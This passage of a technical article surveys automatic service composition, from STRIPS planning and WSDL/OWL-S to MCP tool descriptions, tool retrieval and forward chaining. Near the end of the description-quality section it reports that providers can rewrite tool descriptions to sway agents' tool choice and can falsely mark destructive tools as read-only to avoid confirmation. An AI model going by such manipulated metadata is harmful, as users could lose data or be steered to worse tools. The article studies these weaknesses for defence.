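# Automatic service composition: from AI planning over web services to tool-calling language models

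## What service composition is and the terms it needs

Service composition is the task of combining existing software services into a workflow that does something none of them does alone. A service is a program that other programs call over a network, with declared inputs and outputs. A weather service, for example, takes a place and a date and returns a forecast. Programmers have long composed services by hand, reading the documentation and writing the code that connects them. In automatic composition, a program receives a request, finds services that could help, works out which to call and in what order, and calls them. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions, began working on the problem in the 1990s. Tool calling by language models now poses much the same problem.

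Definitions of a service vary in strictness. *What is a Web Service?*, a page from W3C, the Web's standards consortium, ties the term to two formats of the early 2000s, WSDL for describing a service and SOAP for exchanging messages with it. Sheng, Qiao and colleagues (2014), in *Web services composition*, also include the lighter "RESTful" services, which programs call with ordinary Web requests. The wider definition fits this subject better because combining services hardly depends on the message format.

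A request often needs several services because the one that holds the answer requires an input that the user does not have. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives an example from the Internet Softbot, a University of Washington program that carried out requests by operating Internet utilities. A user might want a researcher's e-mail address. The utility netfind could supply addresses, but it required the person's institution or city. The softbot could search bibliographic databases for a technical report by that researcher, read the institution off the report, and pass it to netfind. Other requests need several services because they have several parts, as when a traveller wants both a flight and a hotel.

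A service's *signature* is the inputs it requires and the outputs it returns. A *composition* is a set of service calls, with their order and data flow, that together meet a request. Data flow means which output feeds which input; in the softbot's case, the institution on the report feeds netfind. A *workflow* is a process written out as steps, with the order and conditions under which each step runs. Rao and Su (2005), in *A Survey of Automated Web Service Composition Methods*, note that the two ideas are close and divide the field by who supplies the workflow. In some systems a person writes the steps and the program only finds a service for each, while in others the user states a goal and some constraints, and the program must also produce the steps.

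### A toy catalogue

A catalogue is the set of services available for a request. The toy catalogue below has five services, few enough to check every composition by hand.

| Service | Inputs it requires | Outputs it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_city` | city | latitude, longitude |
| `resolve_date` | day, such as "Friday" | calendar date |
| `forecast` | latitude, longitude, date | weather |
| `find_airport` | latitude, longitude | airport code |
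| `flight_status` | flight number | delay |

Suppose a user asks what the weather will be in Lisbon on Friday. Only `forecast` returns weather, and the user has supplied none of its three inputs. `lookup_city` turns "Lisbon" into a latitude and a longitude, `resolve_date` turns "Friday" into a date, and then `forecast` can run. The first two calls do not depend on each other, so they can run in either order or at the same time. `find_airport` could also run once `lookup_city` has returned the coordinates, but its output isn't needed to answer the question.

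Suppose the user asks whether a flight to Lisbon is late but gives no flight number. The catalogue contains a service for delays and a service for airports, but neither returns a flight number, so no composition can answer the question. The system should ask the user for the number, because if it guesses, it will get back the delay for the wrong flight.

The mismatch between a city name and a pair of coordinates also occurs outside toy examples. In *Service Composition in the ChatGPT Era*, Aiello and Georgievski (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a program that takes a country and reports the weather in its capital and the exchange rate of its currency. The model produced plausible code in under a minute and picked a currency service that the request had not named. But the code passed a city name to a weather service that accepts only latitude and longitude. After some back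 and forth, the model fixed the error by adding OpenStreetMap to supply the coordinates, as `lookup_city` does here.

A signature doesn't fully describe what a service does. `resolve_date` gives a different answer next week than it gives today, but its signature doesn't show that. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a weather service that takes two decimal numbers and a string and returns an integer. A program that is given only those types cannot determine whether the integer is a temperature or a count of parking spaces.

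The most serious omission is what a call does to the world. *Semantic Web Services* (McIlraith, Son and Zeng, 2001) separates *information-providing* services, such as a flight timetable, from *world-altering* services, such as a flight-booking program. Its example is a customer who buys a book online. She knows that the shop will debit her card and post her a parcel, but a description that lists only inputs and outputs includes neither consequence. All five services in the toy catalogue provide information, so a mistaken call wastes only a moment, whereas a mistaken call to a service that books seats would cost money.

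### Composition as a planning problem

To represent the consequences of using a service, McIlraith and colleagues treated each service as an action, as the term is used in planning research. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of a description of the starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal. A planner is a program that searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. For Vuković and Robinson (2011), in *Planning Based Service Composition*, one attraction of the approach is that users can make a request as a set of goal conditions, without naming the services.

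The standard notation takes its name from STRIPS, an early planner. A planning problem has four parts:

- F, a finite set of facts;
- I, the initial state, which is the subset of F true at the start;
- A, a set of actions, where each action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*), add effects Add(*a*) and delete effects Del(*a*), all of them subsets of F;
- G, the goal, which is the subset of F that must be true at the end.

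A state *s* is the set of facts true at some moment. An action can run in *s* only if *s* contains all of Pre(*a*). Running it produces a new state by the successor rule, given here as in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026):

s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Running an action removes the facts it deletes from the state, then puts in the facts it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G.

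The Lisbon request fits this form if each fact records that the system has a certain piece of data. Then I = {city, day} and G = {weather}. For `forecast`, the preconditions are {latitude, longitude, date} and the add effects are {weather}. One plan runs as follows:

- start: {city, day}
- after `lookup_city`: {city, day, latitude, longitude}
- after `resolve_date`: {city, day, latitude, longitude, date}
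- after `forecast`: {city, day, latitude, longitude, date, weather}

Swapping the first two calls gives another valid plan. A plan that starts with `forecast` is invalid because the initial state does not meet its preconditions. The toy example has nine facts (city, day, latitude, longitude, date, weather, airport code, flight number, delay), which makes 2⁹ = 512 conceivable states, and each further fact doubles the number. But the five services can reach only eight of these states from the initial state. Much of a planner's speed comes from examining only a few of the conceivable states.

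No facts are deleted in the trace, because a service that only returns data has no delete effects. Rao and Su's example of logging in to a website shows why deletion is needed. The action `log_in` requires {username, password, logged_out}, adds {logged_in} and deletes {logged_out}. Applying it to a state that contains only the three required facts gives {username, password, logged_in}. The username and password remain because using data does not use it up, but `logged_out` is deleted because it is no longer true.

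Textbooks and papers differ on whether an action adds or deletes facts first. *Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) adds first. The order matters only when an action adds and deletes the same fact. An action that renews a login session might do this, deleting "session valid" for the old session and adding it for the new one. The user then ends up with a valid session only if the deletion comes first.

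Bare facts such as "latitude" are ambiguous when a request mentions two cities. If the user asks whether Lisbon or Oslo will be warmer on Friday, one call to `lookup_city` makes "latitude" true without specifying which city's latitude is known. Planning languages therefore give facts and actions arguments. `lookup_city(x)` is an *action schema*, a template that yields one action for Lisbon and another for Oslo, each with its own effects. The comparison then takes five calls: two to `lookup_city`, one to `resolve_date` and two to `forecast`. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) shows how PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language that most planners accept as input, expresses STRIPS problems with predicates and variables.

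This kind of planning assumes that the program has complete information about the initial state and that every action has the effects given in its description. Services fit both assumptions poorly. `forecast` may time out, and even when it works, the planner can establish beforehand only that the system will *have* the weather, not whether it will rain. This limitation doesn't affect the Lisbon request, but it matters if the user wants an outdoor table booked in case of sun and an indoor one otherwise.

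A tool-calling agent handles the Lisbon request differently. It is a language model run in a loop with a catalogue of *tools*, which are services or functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its inputs. The model receives the request and the catalogue, then emits a structured call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives a value for each input, such as `lookup_city` with the city "Lisbon". The model cannot run the tool itself, so an ordinary program reads the call, runs the service and adds the result, here Lisbon's coordinates, to the model's input. The model uses that result to produce its next call, and the loop continues until it writes an answer instead of a call. A planner can lay out all three calls before any service runs, so a person or another program can inspect them first. In the basic agent loop, the model writes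 each call only after the earlier ones have returned results, so the complete composition exists only as a record of what the agent did.

### The six phases and a short history

Finding the right sequence of calls is one part of service composition. In *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition*, Georgievski and Aiello (2025) divide the process into six phases: request specification, discovery, composition, execution, monitoring and adaptation.

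In request specification, the system establishes what the user wants, turning a question such as "Will I need an umbrella in Lisbon on Friday?" into a goal about weather, a place and a day. In discovery, it searches for services that could meet some part of that goal. A program can read every description when there are five services, but Sheng and colleagues cited a count of 28,606 Web services from 7,739 providers, and searching that many is a separate problem. In the composition phase, the system selects among the candidates, orders the calls, checks that each output suits the input it feeds, and weighs qualities such as price and speed.

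Execution means running the calls. Monitoring means tracking the individual services and the composition as a whole while they run, and adaptation means changing the composition when something goes wrong. If `forecast` stops responding and another weather service takes the same inputs, the system can substitute it. If the only alternative takes an airport code and a date, substitution fails and the system has to compose again, this time including `find_airport`, which the original composition didn't need.

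Earlier authors divided composition into different phases. Rao and Su's five phases begin with providers advertising their services and end with execution, with no phase for repair. Sheng and colleagues have four phases and include monitoring in execution. Georgievski and Aiello's version is the most useful of the three for judging language-model agents because it gives failure and recovery their own places in the sequence. They acknowledge that the sequence is a simplification because phases can overlap. A tool-calling agent may compose, execute and adapt within a single turn of its loop. Georgievski and Aiello also reviewed nine studies that applied language models to composition, and only one covered all six phases.

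Aiello and Georgievski rate how much of this a machine does unaided on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 2 registries find services automatically and software helps to draw the composition, but a person steps in when execution fails. At Level 5 the system infers the user's goals by observation and handles failures itself. In 2025 Georgievski and Aiello placed most established techniques, including planning, at around Level 2.

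By 1994 Etzioni and Weld's softbot was using a planner to chain Internet utilities. Standard formats for describing services arrived around 2000, and in 2001 McIlraith and colleagues proposed adding machine-readable preconditions and effects to these descriptions. A decade of heavy research followed, including work on systems such as Golog and SHOP2, which start from a procedure written in advance. In 2023 Aiello and Georgievski wrote that the field had made little progress in ten years and that ChatGPT might revive it. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* (2025) is part of that revival and uses language models that work from service descriptions combining ordinary prose with structured lists of inputs and outputs. Tool-calling agents now compose services from similar descriptions, usually with no formal statement of what a call will change.

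## Describing services and finding candidates

A program calling an unfamiliar service needs to know where to send the request, which inputs to include, what will come back, what must be true beforehand and what the call will change. It also needs to know what each value means, which a data type alone doesn't specify. The description formats of the past 25 years cover different parts of this list. The examples below describe `forecast` from the toy catalogue, with two invented restrictions: it covers only the next ten days, and it works only for accounts with a subscription.

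### From WSDL to MCP tools

WSDL, the Web Services Description Language, covers the syntax of a call. The core of a WSDL 1.1 description of `forecast` looks like this:

```xml
<message name="ForecastRequest">
  <part name="latitude"  type="xsd:decimal"/>
  <part name="longitude" type="xsd:decimal"/>
  <part name="date"      type="xsd:date"/>
</message>
<message name="ForecastResponse">
  <part name="weather"   type="xsd:string"/>
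</message>
<portType name="WeatherPort">
  <operation name="forecast">
    <input  message="tns:ForecastRequest"/>
    <output message="tns:ForecastResponse"/>
  </operation>
</portType>
```

The rest of the file gives the message protocol and the network address, which is enough for a programmer's tools to generate code that calls the service. But WSDL has no field for the ten-day limit or the subscription, and the type `xsd:decimal` can represent either a price or a latitude.

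A group of researchers that included McIlraith submitted OWL-S to W3C in 2004 to fill these gaps. An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile advertises what the service does, so that others can find it. The process model lists inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. The grounding links all this to the real call, usually by naming a WSDL operation and the message part that carries each input. In simplified notation:

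```
process forecast
  input         latitude   : geo:Latitude
  input         longitude  : geo:Longitude
  input         date       : time:Date
  output        weather    : met:WeatherReport
  precondition  date is at most 10 days ahead
  precondition  account has an active subscription
  effect        none
grounding       WSDL operation "forecast"
                latitude -> message part "latitude", and so on
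```

Names such as `geo:Latitude` refer to concepts in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. If two service descriptions use the same ontology, `geo:Latitude` means the same thing in both, even if the services use different field names. The effect is "none" because `forecast` only returns data. A service that books restaurant tables would list the reservation and the charge as effects. OWL-S allows conditions on effects, so the description could also cover what happens when the bank declines the card.

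The Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO), a European project of the same period, separated conditions on input data, called *preconditions*, from conditions on the world, called *assumptions*. The ten-day limit is a precondition, and the subscription is an assumption. WSDL-S, a 2005 proposal from IBM and the University of Georgia, required less work from authors, who kept their WSDL files and added pointers from parts of them to ontology concepts, with optional preconditions and effects. W3C standardized the idea in 2007 as SAWSDL, which kept the pointers but dropped the preconditions and effects. Few providers adopted any of these formats, partly because the annotation took so much work.

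Most Web services are now RESTful, and OpenAPI is the de facto standard for describing them, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OOPS*, note. The `forecast` entry might read:

```yaml
/forecast:
  get:
    parameters:
      - {name: latitude,  in: query, required: true, schema: {type: number}}
      - {name: longitude, in: query, required: true, schema: {type: number}}
      - {name: date, in: query, required: true, schema: {type: string, format: date}}
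    responses:
      "200":
        description: Weather at that place on that date
        content:
          application/json:
            schema: {type: object, properties: {weather: {type: string}}}
```

Like WSDL, OpenAPI has no ontology and no fields for preconditions or effects, though the request method gives a clue to an operation's effect. By convention, GET reads data and POST creates something.

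The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives language-model applications a uniform way to list and call tools. The programs that offer the tools are called MCP servers. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A definition of `forecast` in the current format:

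```json
{
  "name": "forecast",
  "description": "Weather forecast for a point, up to 10 days ahead. Needs a subscription.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "latitude":  {"type": "number", "minimum": -90,  "maximum": 90},
      "longitude": {"type": "number", "minimum": -180, "maximum": 180},
      "date":      {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["latitude", "longitude", "date"]
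  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"weather": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["weather"]
  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}
}
```

The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), makes the output schema and annotations optional and has no field for preconditions or effects. The forecast tool's ten-day limit and subscription requirement therefore appear only as prose. If the model overlooks them, the server rejects the call and returns an error, such as the specification's example that a departure date must be in the future. Discovering a precondition through an error does little harm when the call requests a forecast, but it does more when the call is the fourth of five and the first three have already made bookings.

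Two changes in the July version make descriptions more informative. Schemas may now use the full JSON Schema vocabulary, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so an author can require either a period or a pair of start and end dates. The new version also removes sessions, in which a server remembered a client between calls. A shopping service, for example, now returns a basket number from `create_basket`, and the model passes that number to `add_item`, so the dependency between the two calls becomes an ordinary match of output to input.

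MCP's closest equivalent to declared effects is its set of annotations, which are four yes-or-no hints. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, which is the old distinction between information-providing and world-altering services. `destructiveHint` separates changes that destroy something from changes that only add, `idempotentHint` marks a call that is safe to repeat, and `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside parties. None of them identifies *what* changes, so a planner could not use them to check that a plan reaches its goal. The maintainers explain in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that an application should assume by default that a tool without annotations can alter and destroy things. Under that rule, an application would ask the user to confirm a harmless call to `forecast` if the tool's developer had left out `readOnlyHint`.

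| Format | Inputs | Outputs | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSDL 1.1 | Data types required | Data types required if anything comes back | No field | No field |
| OWL-S | Concept required for each input | Concept required for each output | Optional | Optional |
| WSMO | Optional logical conditions | Optional logical conditions | Optional, for data and world separately | Optional |
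| WSDL-S | As WSDL, plus optional concepts | As WSDL, plus optional concepts | Optional | Optional |
| OpenAPI 3.0 | Schema required for each parameter | Response entry required, schema optional | No field | No field; request method is a clue |
| MCP (July 2026) | Schema required | Schema optional | No field | No field; four optional hints |

Developers usually leave the optional MCP fields empty. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tool definitions from 100 popular servers and found an output schema on 234 (13%) and annotations on 325 (18%). *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, which examined the source code of 22 servers in June 2026, found that GitHub's server declares no output schemas. In another server, the developers had written the schemas, but a software layer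 removed them before they reached any client.

Without output schemas, a program has little basis for determining which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to others. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) ran software that links tools by comparing their declared outputs and inputs. It found no links among the 257 tools of MCP-Bench, a test set of real MCP servers, because none of them declares an output schema. A language model then proposed 254 links based on the tools' prose descriptions.

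### Matching by meaning

Even complete schemas would not establish when one service's output can serve as another's input. In JSON Schema, a city and a flight number are both strings, so comparing types alone would let `flight_status` receive "Lisbon". Comparing ontology concepts is a stricter test. In 2002, Massimo Paolucci and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University defined four degrees of match, which later work on composition adapted. The table shows how they apply to `lookup_city`, which takes a City as input, in an ontology where every capital is a city and every city is a place.

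| Degree | Relation of the output to the required input | Output offered to `lookup_city` | Can the call go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same concept | City | Yes |
| Plug-in | More specific concept | Capital | Yes |
| Subsumes | More general concept | Place | Only if this place happens to be a city |
| Fail | Neither contains the other | Flight number | No |

An input can accept a value of a more specific concept than the one it declares, because every instance of the specific concept is also an instance of the general one. If `lookup_city` works for all cities, it works for capitals. A value of a more general concept may not work, since a service that returns places may return a mountain, which is not a valid input for `lookup_city`. A composer can still use this second kind of match, called "subsumes", if it adds a check at run time or if no better match exists.

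Paolucci's original rule compared a user's request with a provider's advertisement, and for outputs it ran in the opposite direction. A seller that advertises vehicles counted as a plug-in match for someone who wants a sports car, on the assumption that it sells every kind of vehicle. That assumption is reasonable when a buyer is looking for sellers, but unsafe when connecting two calls, because the second service receives one particular value.

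These tests work only if both authors use the same ontology or someone has mapped one ontology to the other. They also grade how well inputs and outputs match, without checking particular values. Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul (2026), in *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery*, object that a buyer of cloud services needs offers that meet the stated requirements, and a graded score doesn't show whether they do. For example, a database service may match the requested concept exactly but be unavailable in the region where the customer needs it.

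### From registries to tool search

A program has to find a service's description before it can match the service. Ariba, IBM and Microsoft launched UDDI, a standard for service registries, in 2000. Providers registered their contact details, their line of business and pointers to technical descriptions such as WSDL files, and developers searched by name or category. A search under "weather" might find `forecast`, but UDDI had no way to search for a service that takes coordinates and a date and returns the weather. Ontology matchmakers, including Paolucci's, added that kind of search on top of the registry, but they remained research systems. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public UDDI registry in 2006.

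Afsar (2026) found in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* that the official MCP registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers between 14 July and 22 August 2026. Single providers also have very large catalogues. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports 30,000 entries for the automation company Zapier.

The simplest way to let a language model choose among tools is to put every tool's description in its prompt. This works well for short lists and less well as they grow. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 500 requests each, with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool for 98.4% of requests with 10 tools and about 88% with 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell by a similar amount. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study is better evidence that long lists cause errors than of how many errors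 a current model would make.

Longer lists also cost more, because the model reads them again at every step. Many applications therefore use a *retriever*, a program that selects a few tools for the model to see. A lexical retriever such as BM25 scores each description by the words it shares with the request. A dense retriever uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between request *q* and description *d*:

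cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the Lisbon weather request is (0.6, 0.8), `forecast` is (0.8, 0.6) and `resolve_date` is (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity with the request is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for `forecast` and 0.6 for `resolve_date`. The retriever correctly ranks `forecast` first. But the request also needs `resolve_date`, whose description, about turning day names into calendar dates, has little in common with a question about weather. Similarity search favours tools that resemble the request, and a tool that only supplies an input often doesn't resemble it.

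In *tool search*, the model receives a search function and writes its own queries, so it can search for a date converter when `forecast` turns out to require a date.

### How often retrieval finds every tool

Zhang measured this problem directly. *Recall at k* is the share of a request's required tools that appear among the first *k* tools in the retriever's list. *Completeness at k* is the share of requests for which those *k* tools include every required tool. If the top three tools for the Lisbon request are `forecast`, `find_airport` and `lookup_city`, recall is two thirds, but the agent cannot finish the job because the set is incomplete. Recall can be high even when many sets are incomplete. A retriever that found each required tool 90% of the time, independently, would find all the tools for a six-tool request only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

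Zhang first tested five retrievers on ToolRet, a collection of 7,961 requests. The top ten results contained the right tool 58% to 67% of the time for requests that need one tool, but contained the full set only 8% to 17% of the time for requests that need four or more. The embedding model bge-base was best or tied for best on single-tool requests, but two other methods overtook it on requests that need two or three tools. More than half of ToolRet's requests need a single tool, so a developer who chose a retriever by its overall score could choose the wrong one for composition.

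The main comparison used 345 requests over the 456 functions of AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and 103 tasks over the 257 tools of MCP-Bench. The AppWorld requests typically need six functions each.

| Method | How it selects tools | Complete at 16, AppWorld | Complete at 16, MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 0% | 13% |
| bge-base | Embedding similarity | 2% | 27% |
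| Split, then bge-base | A model divides the request into parts and searches for each | 4% | 36% |
| MCP-Zero | A model asks for a kind of server, then for a tool | 0% | 24% |
| Graph-of-Skills | Similarity plus links between tools | 10% | 24% |
| AnyTool | A model browses a hierarchy of apps and tools | 30% | 40% |
| COLT | A retriever trained on requests from the same catalogue | 33% | 58% |

AnyTool, one of the two better methods, made a median of 31 to 38 language-model calls per request and took about five minutes. The other, COLT, makes no such calls, but it needed 75 to 90 example requests with the right tools marked, which the owner of a new catalogue doesn't have. When COLT missed tools, it tended to rank them just below the cut-off, so a longer list would recover many of them. When AnyTool missed functions, it had usually found the one that the request names but stopped before collecting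 those that produce its inputs. This is the same as the earlier `resolve_date` problem, and it was the main cause in 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete AppWorld requests.

Agents often fail when the retrieved set lacks a function they need. Zhang gave an AppWorld agent COLT's top 16 functions on 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete and on 2 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the correct functions for those 39, the agent solved 26, so most of the failures came from retrieval rather than tool use.

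The percentages probably understate what a good application can do today. Each catalogue is roughly 60,000 tokens (word fragments) and fits in a current model's prompt, so neither strictly needs a retriever. Zhang used DeepSeek-V3.2 for every step that involved a language model, and a stronger model might browse AnyTool's hierarchy more thoroughly. Some requests also have more than one workable set of tools, which *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gives as a reason to read recall figures with caution. The AppWorld labels come from experts and the agent test supports them, but Zhang derived the MCP-Bench sets from task plans, which may include tools that an agent doesn't need.

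Other work improves the index that the retriever searches. *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (2025) searches jointly for tools and the servers that host them, across 70 servers and 527 tools. It beat earlier methods by a similar margin with each of eight embedding models, which suggests that the structure of the index mattered more than the choice of model.

Another weakness of similarity search is that it always returns something, even when nothing in the catalogue fits. For example, no service in the toy catalogue supplies a flight number, but a request for one would return `flight_status` because its description is the closest. Meflah and colleagues avoid this by having a language model turn the user's request into a structured list of required services and values, which an ordinary program then checks against the providers' catalogues. The program returns only existing offers that meet every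 requirement. If there are none, the language model proposes ways to relax the request and the user picks one. On 70 test requests, the method found more of the suitable offers than direct prompting did and invented none. The exact check works because cloud catalogues list region, memory and price as data. Most MCP tools describe what they can do only in prose, so such a checker could test little of it.

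### Vague, stale and false descriptions

A model that chooses tools by their descriptions depends on how well those descriptions are written. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, used a language model to score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions and an unclear statement of purpose in 56%. The first figure is high largely because their standard is strict and counts a missing statement of limitations as a defect. The second is more worrying, since a model needs to know what a tool is for to decide whether to use it.

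One example of a vague description comes from a tool for historical share prices. The description offered a choice between a period and "start and end", but didn't define start and end as inputs or give a date format. When users asked about a particular month, the model used the period option and downloaded years of prices. No call failed, but answers became slower and more expensive. A version with explicit start and end dates fixed the problem.

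Fixing these defects helps agents only modestly. When Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions in full, agents' success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps and did worse in about one case in six. Shorter rewrites often worked as well as full ones, and leaving out the usage examples made no measurable difference. An author with limited time would do best to write only a clear statement of the purpose and inputs.

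Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with the code behind them across 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave an input the wrong meaning, 3,093 that didn't explain what the tool returns and 773 that left out a side effect. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, did the sorting. The study also found repeated tool names in 73% of cases, so an application that identifies tools by name alone may call the wrong one. But Afsar found no near-duplicate descriptions from different servers among some 2,700 tools, so a model that reads whole descriptions can tell most tools apart.

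A poor description can also keep a tool from being considered. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested embedding retrieval on 121 tools, concludes that no embedding model can make up for poor documentation.

Language models can write much of the missing documentation from source code. Chen and colleagues' system finds the files that handle each kind of request, then has a model draft the OpenAPI entry and correct it. They tested the system on 12 services in five programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of generated entries that are correct with the share of true entries found, averaged over 97% for inputs and responses and over 92% for constraints on inputs, such as a maximum value. Anyone who has the code can therefore produce signatures with little effort. The system doesn't attempt to describe preconditions and effects, which OpenAPI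 has no place for.

A service description may become outdated after it is written. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers from the registry's locally installed JavaScript packages and tried to start each one once. Only 195 (48.8%) responded properly, while another 53 needed credentials and 150 never started. A second attempt might have worked for a few, and remotely run servers may fare differently, but a registry entry is weak evidence that a service works. Afsar also cites Bharti, who tracked 19,099 registry servers for 89 days and found that 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time. MCP lets a server announce changes to its tool list and state how long a client may keep a copy, but these features help only if someone updates the description when the code changes.

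A model that recommends services from memory relies on even older information. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution*, note that such models name services that have changed or never existed. Their system edits the model's stored associations when services change and blocks any output that is not a name in the current catalogue. A tool-calling agent avoids most of these errors because the application supplies the current descriptions with each request.

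Schemas catch few false descriptions because they check only the form of the data. In Afsar's sample, the 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, and none had a seriously malformed schema. A tool with a valid schema can still be described wrongly. If `forecast` was described as returning a temperature in Celsius and its provider switched to Fahrenheit, a value of 72 would still pass the schema check, and the agent would report a dangerous heatwave in Lisbon.

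Some tool providers have a motive to write misleading descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, showed that editing a tool's description, without changing the tool, can sharply increase how often models use it. Wang and colleagues also found that, among servers that did identical work, the one with the best-written description received 72% of the choices, against a baseline of 20%. A provider can gain that advantage by describing its tool accurately or by overstating what it does, and a model that sees only the text cannot tell which.

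False hints about effects can do more harm. A server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and an application that trusted the hint would skip the confirmation that might have prevented the deletion. Under the MCP specification, applications must therefore distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Honest authors also often leave annotations out. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools had none.

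## Chaining services by their inputs and outputs

Once a program has a list of candidate services and their signatures, it can look for a composition simply by matching outputs to inputs. The request consists of the concepts that the user can supply, *I*, and the concepts that the user wants, *O*. For the Lisbon question, I = {city, day} and O = {weather}. If in(s) and out(s) are the inputs and outputs of a service s, the task is to find an ordered list of services s₁, …, sₙ that meets three conditions, given here in a simplified form of the definition by Weise, Bleul and Geihs (2007), in *Web Service Composition Systems for the Web Service Challenge*:

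- I covers in(s₁);
- for every later service sᵢ, I ∪ out(s₁) ∪ … ∪ out(sᵢ₋₁) covers in(sᵢ);
- I ∪ out(s₁) ∪ … ∪ out(sₙ) covers O.

A set of data covers an input if it contains the input's concept or a more specific one. These two cases correspond to the exact and plug-in matches described earlier.

### Forward chaining

The standard method starts from the data in I and works forward. A service *fires* when the known data cover all its inputs. At this stage, the method only records the firing and does not run the service.

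1. Set the known data K to I.
2. If K covers O, stop and report success.
3. Find every service that has not fired yet and whose inputs K covers. If there are none, stop and report that no composition exists.
4. Fire all of these services together as one round, add their outputs to K, and return to step 2.

On the toy catalogue, the Lisbon request takes two rounds.

| Round | Services that fire | Data added to K |
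|---|---|---|
| Start | None | city, day |
| 1 | `lookup_city`, `resolve_date` | latitude, longitude, date |
| 2 | `forecast`, `find_airport` | weather, airport code |

`flight_status` never fires because no service returns a flight number. `find_airport` fires even though the answer doesn't need it, because the forward pass doesn't use the goal.

A backward pass removes such extras. It starts with O as its list of wanted items. For each item on the list that the user did not supply, it selects a service that produced the item and adds that service's inputs to the list. Weather leads to `forecast`, which needs latitude, longitude and date. These lead to `lookup_city` and `resolve_date`, which need only the city and the day. The pass never selects `find_airport`, so the program drops it.

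The backward pass should take each item from the round in which it first appeared. Suppose the catalogue also had an `airport_location` service that turned an airport code into coordinates. A pass that ignored this rule could take the coordinates from `airport_location` and the airport code from `find_airport`, which needs coordinates, so neither service could run.

When forward chaining fails, no sequence of calls can answer the request with that catalogue and those descriptions. For the earlier question about a late flight to Lisbon, the program can call `lookup_city` and then `find_airport`, but it can go no further, and changing the order of the calls would not help. The program can also trace the failure to the missing flight number and ask the user for it.

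### Why the search is fast

Every round except a failed last one fires at least one new service, so a catalogue of *w* services needs at most w + (w − 1) + … + 1 = w(w + 1)/2 checks of whether a service can fire. For 20 services, that is at most 210 checks, whereas there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order them. The maximum number of checks grows with the square of the catalogue's size, so the program can decide in *polynomial time* whether a composition exists.

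The search is this fast because known data only accumulate. Firing a service never stops another from firing, so the program never has to undo a choice. In planning terms, the services are actions without delete effects. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, prove that a planner can solve any solvable problem of this kind in polynomial time, with one forward pass that builds up the facts in layers and one backward sweep that collects a plan. They use this result in a planner for harder problems, which ignores delete effects when it estimates the distance to the goal.

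When actions have delete effects, their order can matter. If a shop shows its newcomer discount only to visitors who have not logged in, a plan that begins with `log_in` can no longer get the discount. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Forward chaining also finds a composition with the fewest rounds, since every service fires as early as it can. It may not find one with the fewest services. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) points out that finding one is much harder, even without delete effects.

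Programs that search backward from the goal can lose the speed advantage, because they have to guess which service should supply each missing input. Weise and colleagues timed three such programs and found that speed depended heavily on the search method. On one request over 2,000 services, an exhaustive program, which tried shorter compositions before longer ones, took 200 seconds. A greedy program, which always extended the partial composition that looked closest to completion, took at most 16 milliseconds. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate compositions, solved every request but took 24 seconds on one that the greedy program solved in 63 milliseconds.

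### From SWORD to the service match graph

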